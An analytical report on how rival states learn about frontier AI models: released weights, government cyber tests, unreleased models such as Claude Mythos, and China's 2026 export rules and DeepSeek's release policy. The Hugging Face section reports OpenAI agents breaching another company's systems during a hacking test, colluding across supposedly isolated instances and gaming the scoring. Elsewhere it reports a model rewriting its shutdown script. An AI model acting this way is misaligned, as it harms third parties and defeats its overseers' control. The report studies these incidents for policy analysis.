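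The estimates do agree that American developers were ahead throughout, by months rather than years, if released models are a fair guide. The estimates all exclude unreleased models, as Raschka notes of his own figures. The public record and government testing are enough for decisions that depend only on who leads in public models. But a decision that depends on whether the lead is three months or eight, such as one based on how long defenders have to repair their systems, needs a much better measurement than anyone has made.

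### Access before and after release

CAISI did not need a treaty to test V4, because DeepSeek had published the weights for its own commercial reasons. CAISI's evaluation is the strongest support for the claim that openness makes a formal channel redundant, at least for judging a model already on the market. A declaration from Beijing that V4 performed at the level of GPT-5 would have added nothing to what Washington knew by 1 May, and Washington would have trusted it less than CAISI's own results.

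Testing the American models required more cooperation. For the GLM-5.2 and K3 tests, CAISI and UK AISI used versions of the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, so that the models would not refuse to carry out attacks. The public can't get these versions, so American companies had to supply them or permit their use, under arrangements that China's government does not have. Chinese officials who wanted to repeat the comparison would have to test the American models with the safeguards on. They would probably underestimate the American models' cyber ability, and therefore how far behind the Chinese models were.

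Even a perfect test is less useful when its results come late. CAISI published its evaluation of V4 a week after the model's release, and the joint test of K3 also took a week. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the model came out, but didn't publish it until 17 July, the day after K3 overtook GLM-5.2.

If Moonshot had given foreign testers K3 before the launch, as some American developers do with their own models, the cyber results could have come out with the announcement. That would have been a modest gain, sparing investors and journalists a week of guessing. But Amodei and Musk were wrong by six months or more about a model that had not yet been released. Moonshot's staff must have seen K3's scores rise during training, and they could have corrected those forecasts before any outsider had a model to test.

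## Claude Mythos and unreleased models: what rivals cannot test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it would not sell it to the general public. In the company's tests, Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. Later that month DeepSeek released V4 for anyone to download, but a rival government could neither download Mythos nor buy access to it.

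### The announcement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos runs to more than 240 pages and covers benchmark scores, safety tests and some reckless actions by early versions of the model. The company had never published such a document for a model it was not selling. It also disclosed that its staff had begun using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the official announcement, following a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems.

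Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos on condition that they used it for cybersecurity, but named only 12 of them, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among those named. Two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was also using Mythos, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In its announcement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had better safeguards. Willison found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

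Others had reason to doubt Anthropic's claims about Mythos, because at first nearly everything known about the model came from the company itself. Anthropic may also soon sell shares to the public, and it benefits from a reputation for building a model too powerful to release.

### What UK AISI could add

Anthropic also let government bodies test the model, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the public independent figures. On hacking puzzles of expert difficulty, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack later used on Kimi K3, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.6. (K3 averaged 17 in July.)

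UK AISI also reported that Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial equipment. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test did not show how well it could attack the industrial ones. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so even a tester with full access had found only a lower bound on its abilities.

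A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had also shortened its estimate of how long AI's hacking ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and it was unclear whether this was a single jump or a new rate of progress.

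Nobody could have worked these figures out from papers or released models, because the tests required Anthropic's consent. The arrangement was an institutional channel, though between an American company and an allied government. Chinese officials could read the results only because the British published them. Some of the public record about American AI exists because of such channels, which weakens the claim that the record makes them unnecessary.

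### What China could and could not learn

Chinese analysts studied the announcement closely, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated their first reactions, found few who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. A popular technology account observed that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was telling them exactly how strong it was. An anonymous security researcher joked that if the technical report was true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. These readers had the test scores, the names of 12 partners, and the price those partners would eventually pay.

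Rivals could not run Claude Mythos and did not know what flaws it had found. In a passage ChinaTalk translated, analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC complained that Anthropic's partners would learn of flaws and repair them quickly, while Chinese companies using much of the same software would have to search for the flaws themselves. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, expected the problem to grow. It argued that if the best models were no longer on sale, trailing laboratories would find it harder even to learn how those models worked, and the leaders would become more secretive to prevent leaks.

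On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the latest Mythos model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable redirects certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the weaker Opus 4.8. A foreign tester who asked Fable to attack a network might therefore have tested Opus and not learned much about Mythos.

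Chinese users tried Fable despite Anthropic's ban on use from China. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes social media filling with their impressions within days. The US government then ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable and Mythos to US citizens. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable.

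The Chinese government may have learned more by covert means, but this is unproven. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials had imposed the limits partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

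At a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. The meeting was unofficial, but American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the National Security Council was alarmed, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

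### Beijing's reaction

By July, Chinese authorities were "deeply worried" that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China, two people familiar with official meetings told Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The meetings were about restricting foreign access to Chinese models. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reports that in August officials were considering a list of countermeasures and wondered why Anthropic denied China the model even for normal purposes.

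At the end of that month Yuyuantantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, set conditions for talks on AI. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account wanted the United States to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The post was partly a bargaining move, since it accused Washington of using safety to contain China. Still, a government that thought it could learn enough from system cards would have less reason to ask for disclosure and audits.

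Mythos may have given the American and Chinese governments more to discuss. At their first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI and the Chinese criticised American restrictions. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argued that the model might be making AI safety much more important in relations between the two countries.

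Chinese officials mainly feared American intentions. The public record gave them a fairly good idea of what Mythos could do, and UK AISI's results made the danger more credible. But the record did not show whether American agencies were using the model to prepare attacks. Even Axios, which found out that the NSA had Mythos, could not establish how the agency was using it. By Fearon's argument, an American promise not to attack would have been hard to believe, because a government planning an attack could make the same promise. Giving Chinese software companies details of the flaws would have been more convincing, because the companies could check them and the United States would lose the chance to exploit them. American officials alarmed by a request for access would presumably not have agreed to that either.

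### Models used only inside laboratories

Anthropic at least announced Mythos. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) pointed out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be public for months. They argued that companies increasingly keep systems internal that are well ahead of the public ones, and that dangerous abilities appear first in these internal systems.

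American companies have since disclosed more about their unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic's regular risk report mentioned an internal model better than Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart that included an unreleased model from that month. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with charts showing unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released.

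Both companies' charts showed pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer trains it to be an assistant. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Better models have lower losses. Loss is useful for tracking one company's progress, but comparing companies requires that they test on the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Outsiders also can't check the reported loss, because they don't have the model.

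Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, also wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, often far less (机器之心 reported this too). Some of the models below that level advanced the state of the art. A rule that required reports only above 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered them or DeepSeek V3.

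Leaks provide some information about models that rivals cannot test. Mills (2026) used more than two dozen sources to report, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. A foreign analyst would learn from this that powerful unreleased models existed and worried the people who worked with them, but not what the models could do.

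The firmest evidence came from mathematics. On 26 October 2026, the date given in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their internal models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, and the conjecture held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Like a released model, a published proof is hard to fake and gives a lower bound on capability, here for systems that nobody outside the companies could use. The proofs do not show how far the internal models were ahead, since a public model given the same time and computing power might have found a proof too.

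### How long models stay hidden

| Model | Known to exist inside the company | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| Mythos | February 2026 | June 2026, as Fable 5 | about 3½ months |
| Anthropic's August 2026 model | August 2026 | none by 5 December 2026 | at least 3 months |

The first two delays come from *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders that tries to quantify what insiders know. Buck, an AI safety researcher, asks how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job inside a leading AI company. He guesses 2.5 months, close to the median answer of the company staff he asked. He thinks competition has forced companies to release models faster than they did in the days of GPT-4.

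This probably makes a foreign government's position look better than it is. Buck frequently talks to researchers at these companies and hears their gossip, so he knows more than what is public. The estimate is also an average over many subjects. Buck and Anders think insiders' greatest advantage is knowing how companies train models to behave and how their managers respond to signs of trouble, and much of that may never become public.

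Much less is known about unreleased Chinese models. DeepSeek mentioned R1 in its V3 report only a few weeks before releasing R1. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, officials' talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai covered unreleased models, but the story doesn't describe any. The most specific claims come from the cybersecurity company 360, which said early in 2026 that it had AI tools for finding software flaws, according to Insurance Journal (2026). After the Mythos announcement, its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented two tools as rivals to Mythos. The Decoder reported that he said one had found 3,432 flaws, though he also put the best Chinese models 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones. 360 sells security products to the Chinese government, and the number of flaws means little without information about how serious they were.

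Beijing may know more about unreleased American models than Washington knows about unreleased Chinese ones, because American companies have published much more about the models they hold back. This would reverse the usual imbalance. Unless its intelligence agencies have better information, the US government is judging China's unreleased models mainly from the released ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

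Outsiders know even less about what happens while companies build and test these models. They learned of one case in July 2026 because the victim disclosed it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, found an intruder in its systems and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on the 16th. It had worked out that an AI agent was responsible, but did not know which model the agent used or who was running it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

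OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) said its models had carried out the attack while taking an internal test of hacking ability, because they were trying to get the solutions. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, so outsiders might never have heard of it without the break-in.

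Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other companies demanded details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated. OpenAI then invited the independent evaluator METR. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI asked them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

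METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been in contact with each other, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, concluding that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to get the answers.

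Hugging Face could report the damage, but only OpenAI could identify whose agents had caused it, and METR needed OpenAI's records to explain why. The investigation was not redundant, because it added information that was in no public source, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, excluded a later compromise of its own systems, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the work. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some editing and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

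If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no victim to raise the alarm. Such cases are apparently common. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and said that Anthropic had reported similar ones. Much of this came from a risk report for which METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The terms let each company approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report. All four companies are American, and a Chinese laboratory may have had the same trouble with its agents without anyone abroad knowing.

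### Does hidden capability surface anyway?

A defender of public sources could accept all this and reply that such secrets don't last. Mythos supports this reply well. The public had Anthropic's scores six weeks after internal use began and a version of the model in under four months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another model with unusually strong hacking ability, only 16 days after the Mythos announcement. UK AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. Once a state's own companies have matched an ability, the state no longer needs to be told that it exists.

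But by the time one hidden model surfaces, the company has another. A rival that relies on releases is always looking at an old picture, and how much it misses depends on the speed of progress. If the length of hacking task that AI can manage doubles every *T* months, and a model stays hidden for *d* months, the hidden model can manage tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*)

With UK AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for *T*, a delay of 3½ months gives a factor of 1.7, and o1's 10-month delay gives 4.4. With the older estimate of 8 months, the factors are 1.4 and 2.4. The same delay can therefore hide a larger advantage when progress is faster.

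The delay may also grow. Competition pushes companies to release their models, but a company whose AI was speeding up its own research might pull so far ahead that it no longer felt that pressure. Buck and Anders expect the leading company to become more secretive in those circumstances, just when outsiders most need to know what it has. Some models and capabilities are never released to the public. Anthropic sells Fable without Mythos's hacking ability, and OpenAI never intended to release its prototype.

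For many decisions, learning about a new model a few months late does no harm. Chip factories, power stations and university courses take years to produce results, so a government planning them needs to know roughly where AI is heading, which it can see from past releases. Learning in February rather than April that Anthropic had Mythos would hardly have changed how many engineers China should train.

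Months matter much more to people who defend computer systems. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. If Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos until Fable came out, defenders would have lost two of the four to seven months they could expect. Even a delay of a few days can be too long. In an October report, Epoch AI found that an open Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. IDC's analysts feared that Chinese companies would learn of flaws only when the fixes were published, which may leave them exposed to such attacks.

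The same goes for working out who is behind an attack. For five days in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell Hugging Face whose agents had broken in. Hugging Face, a private company, could wait. But if the agents had attacked a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have spent those days deciding how to respond to what looked like an American operation. A prompt message from OpenAI or Washington might have prevented a serious mistake, though Beijing would have needed some reason to believe it.

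An agreement to limit AI development would be the most sensitive to delay. Suppose two states promised not to build systems above some level of ability, and one secretly built one. The other could expect no warning from product releases, since the cheat would want to keep the system secret. If the system sped up AI research, the cheat could use the months before discovery to build a better one.

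## China's 2026 export rules and DeepSeek's release policy: openness that can be withdrawn

American officials could test DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 because two Chinese companies chose to publish their best models and the Chinese government let them. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on AI technology, including large models, and on 3 December DeepSeek announced conditions for offering its models for download. Chinese open models kept appearing throughout the autumn, but governments that learn from them now have to consider what they would know if the releases stopped.

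### From closed talks to a public draft

Officials first considered stricter rules. In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times. They also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced technology. Under their proposal, developers of the most sensitive models could not publish them, or could offer them only inside China.

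TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the ministry had also consulted chip companies. Nobody outside the talks knew what would come of them. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised businesses to stop assuming that every new model from Alibaba, Z.ai or DeepSeek would have downloadable weights, advice that would also have been useful to intelligence agencies.

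The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) traces much of the October proposal to the case of Manus, an AI agent. Its developers moved their headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell the company to Meta. Chinese authorities prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus gave up the sale in August. If 荣 is right, officials were mainly worried about foreigners buying Chinese technology, not about foreign governments studying it, though the same rules could be used to prevent either.

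### What Announcement No. 48 covers

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue in Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The catalogue has two parts, as CSET explains in its translation of the 2025 version. Companies may not export technologies in the first part, and in practice they must apply for a licence to export those in the second, longer part.

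The AI technologies on the prohibited list include large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data that matter most to national security. They also include software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, and high-performance agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Tools that use AI to find software flaws would be restricted rather than prohibited.

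For most commercial models the important part is a set of three tests in the annex. According to 荣, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of them:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computing;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold is the same as in President Biden's order, and it would catch few Chinese models. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so Moonshot would have had to train it on

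10²⁶ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

to reach the threshold, more than four times the 35 trillion that Cunningham assumed. The parameter test catches K3 anyway. A developer could avoid this test by building a slightly smaller model, but a small model that performed very well would still meet the third test. That test could therefore have caught a model as efficient as DeepSeek V3, which thresholds based on compute would have missed.

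The problem with the third test is that a model's rank depends on what other companies do. K3 had already slipped to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking by mid-September, so a few more American releases could have taken it out of the top ten without any change to the model. In describing the annex, neither 荣 nor the state-linked social media account Yuyuantantian names the ranking officials would use.

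荣 applied the rules to four leading Chinese models:

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Effect of the draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | over 2 trillion | published | exempt in its published form |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | over 2 trillion | published | exempt in its published form |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | published | in the top ten, but exempt as published |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | over 2 trillion | closed | restricted |

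### Exemptions and licences

The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would not be exempt, but they would qualify for an automatic licence (财新, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026). On the day of the announcement, 商务部 (2026) promised that companies could export almost as soon as they applied. They would still have to apply, however, and the government could later make the licence less automatic.

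The rules do not cover online access. A Chinese company may let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a paid programming interface without a licence, because the technology stays in China. Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. If the company installed it on its own cloud servers abroad, it could get an automatic licence.

The ministry also promised to ease exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. A country's access to Chinese technology could therefore depend partly on whether it joins.

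One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. They must register when they sell a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. They must state who they are, who the recipient is, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the deal.

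DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to the Yuyuantantian commentary *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026). So registration covers open releases but has not delayed them for long. It also gives the Chinese government advance notice of what its companies plan to release, which foreign governments do not get.

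The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries set no date for a final version, and the registration duty lasts until one takes effect. Meanwhile, the draft's technical criteria give foreign analysts a rough guide to what officials thought was advanced in October. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that officials had kept adjusting these criteria for several months to follow the industry's progress. One criterion for multi-agent systems is that at least 60 agents can work together, with 85 percent agreement, in no more than twice the time a single agent would need. CSET similarly took the battery technologies that China added in 2025 as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them.

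### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek's policy governs the company's own decisions. The 12-page summary DeepSeek published on 3 December covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, so approving one does not approve the other.

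DeepSeek treats online and downloadable models separately because it can put filters around an online model, but those filters do not come with downloaded weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company will therefore test, without filters, every model it intends to publish. Its testers will ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

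In each of the four areas, DeepSeek compares the new model's level, *x*, with *o*, the level of the strongest model that anyone can already download, and *f*, the level of the leading models that developers offer only through their own services. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Level in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | *x* < *o* | The ordinary safety evaluation |
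| L2 | *o* ≤ *x* < *f* | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's "red lines"; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | *x* ≥ *f* | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a margin of safety, which the company records internally |

The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release.

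A model graded L1 in every area is less dangerous than models already available for download, so its release is unlikely to alarm a foreign government. Models graded L2 or L3 could alarm one, and these are the models the policy gives DeepSeek grounds to withhold. Because the company grades each area separately, it might also withhold a model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking.

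The levels *o* and *f* will change as other companies release models. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, *o* rises and DeepSeek can publish more without its committee's approval. But if every open developer adopted the same policy, each would need special approval to overtake the others, and the best open models would probably improve more slowly.

The policy could also make DeepSeek's releases more informative. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists what the company promises to publish with each general-purpose model: the number of parameters, a description of the training data, a summary of test results, including outsiders' results, and the reasons for the release decision. By contrast, some of R1's safety information came out only after *Nature*'s referees asked for it. But DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins, and it relies on expert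 judgement instead of fixed limits, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether the company follows its policy. 刘 also doubts that AI companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

### Altered models and withheld ones

A company can also reduce some of a model's abilities before publishing it. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent.

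The change doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. A foreign tester who measured 81 percent would have described the published model accurately but underestimated what Moonshot could build. Outsiders know the 90.5 percent figure only because Moonshot disclosed it, and another company might not. A tester could train the downloaded model on attack material to see how much of the ability returned, but the result would depend partly on the tester's data and skill.

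Alibaba went further with Qwen4-Max in mid-November. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), the company claimed that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it did not release the weights. Alibaba had published Qwen3.8-Max, so withholding Qwen4-Max left outsiders with less information about one of China's most important developers. The export rules may have had nothing to do with the decision, since Alibaba runs a large cloud business and has an obvious commercial reason to withhold the weights of a model that customers will pay to use.

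### Disclosure by American developers

Most leading American companies gave up this kind of openness some time ago. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers added new questions and new companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute, information that a rival state would want.

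Research publishing has become less open too. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish, and that it held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The delay matters little to a university, but it is about as long as most estimates of China's lag behind the United States, so a Chinese laboratory may have worked out the method for itself by the time it reads the paper.

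American companies have become more open about some safety decisions. OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, as 刘 reports. Chinese officials can learn something from such statements about how these companies behave, which they cannot learn from test scores. But they cannot check from outside whether either company really stopped. If they suspect that the pauses are a trick to slow Chinese developers down, little in the public record would change their minds.

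Meta is a partial exception among the large American companies. According to 财新, Meta released an open model in October 2026 that it called America's strongest.

### Will commerce keep the releases coming?

On 17 July 2026, nine days after the news of the restrictive talks, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The speech gives some support to those who expect Chinese openness to last, but Graham Webster warns in Tech Policy Press against reading too much into this line, because Xi's next point was the need for security and control. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

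The commercial reasons for openness are strong, however. Webster says open releases helped Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff. Publishing the weights also lets customers run a model on their own computers, which helps a company with too few chips to both serve them and train its next model. The government also gains, since cheap open models spread Chinese technology abroad and put pressure on American companies' prices.

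The state-linked account 玉渊谭天 has adopted part of the claim that openness makes institutions unnecessary. It argues that testing a model for dangers takes far less computing power than training one, so once the weights are public, research groups and governments around the world can find and reproduce safety problems themselves. This is consistent with the account's August demand for American disclosure and audits if the Chinese government thinks that open weights are sufficient evidence about a model and that closed American models therefore require other evidence.

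The autumn's releases mostly support the optimists. The October draft was much milder towards open models than the summer's talks had suggested, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro while the registration duty was in force. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, though the same document set conditions on them.

But these motives apply to companies that are behind. A company with the best model would attract customers and investors without giving it away, and so might one with plenty of chips. The government could also become less willing to allow releases. Webster argues that Beijing can certainly stop companies from publishing weights, and that it evidently did not regard V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks it entirely possible that a future model's hacking ability will change that judgment. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026),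 the columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly interprets the October proposal as Beijing making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now.

The optimists are therefore probably right about the next few releases. Their argument is weakest for the models that matter most to rival states, because the reasons for publishing a Chinese model would disappear if it overtook the American ones or made serious attacks easy.

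### What a state would lose

Nobody can recall the weights that Chinese companies have already published, and the draft rules contain no provision for doing so. A stop to publishing weights would affect only new models, and foreign governments might still be able to use those online.

| | Open weights | Online access only | Announcement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests with secret questions | yes | no, the developer can see them | no |
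| Tests without the developer's filters | yes | only if the developer agrees | no |
| Traces of the chips used in training | yes | no | no |
| Permanent access to the same version | yes | no | no |
| General impression of ability | yes | yes | only from the developer's scores |

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, evaluated an August version of V4 Pro at DeepSeek's request and published the results on 25 November. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that the model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40 percent of cases without DeepSeek's filters and in 12 percent with them. A foreign government with access only through DeepSeek's service would have seen something like the lower figure, and might have concluded that the model was much safer than it is in the hands of someone who has the weights.

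If online access ended too, analysts would have to extrapolate from old models. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's models gained 6 points between November 2025 and April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. If releases then stopped and progress continued at anywhere from half to twice that rate, the company's best model could gain 3 to 13 points in six months. That 10-point range is wider than the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI found between open and closed models, so an analyst might not know whether Moonshot had caught up or fallen further behind.

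The loss would mainly affect the United States and its allies, whose officials would then know roughly as little about Chinese models as Chinese officials already know about most leading American ones.

### Would a stop be a warning?

A sudden stop in releases could itself be informative. If DeepSeek had published every major model for three years and then withheld one, foreign governments would suspect that the withheld model was unusually powerful. How much they could conclude depends on why companies withhold models.

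Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company has matched the best American models, and the company then does not publish its next model. The table uses invented numbers to show how far the analyst's estimate should move under three practices.

| Practice | Chance of withholding a model that has matched the best | Chance of withholding a weaker model | Analyst's new estimate |
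|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes most models | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| The company withholds mainly its most dangerous models | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| The government bans all open releases | 100% | 100% | 20% |

In the second case, for example, the new estimate is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

DeepSeek's published tiers restrict only some releases, so a foreign analyst can learn something when a release is missing. If DeepSeek offered a new model online but withheld the weights, the analyst could reasonably suspect that the model had reached L2 or L3 in at least one area. Under a general ban, withheld weights would not be evidence of a model's capabilities. A government that wanted to hide its companies' progress would therefore do better to ban all releases at once, preferably before any company had made progress it wanted to hide.

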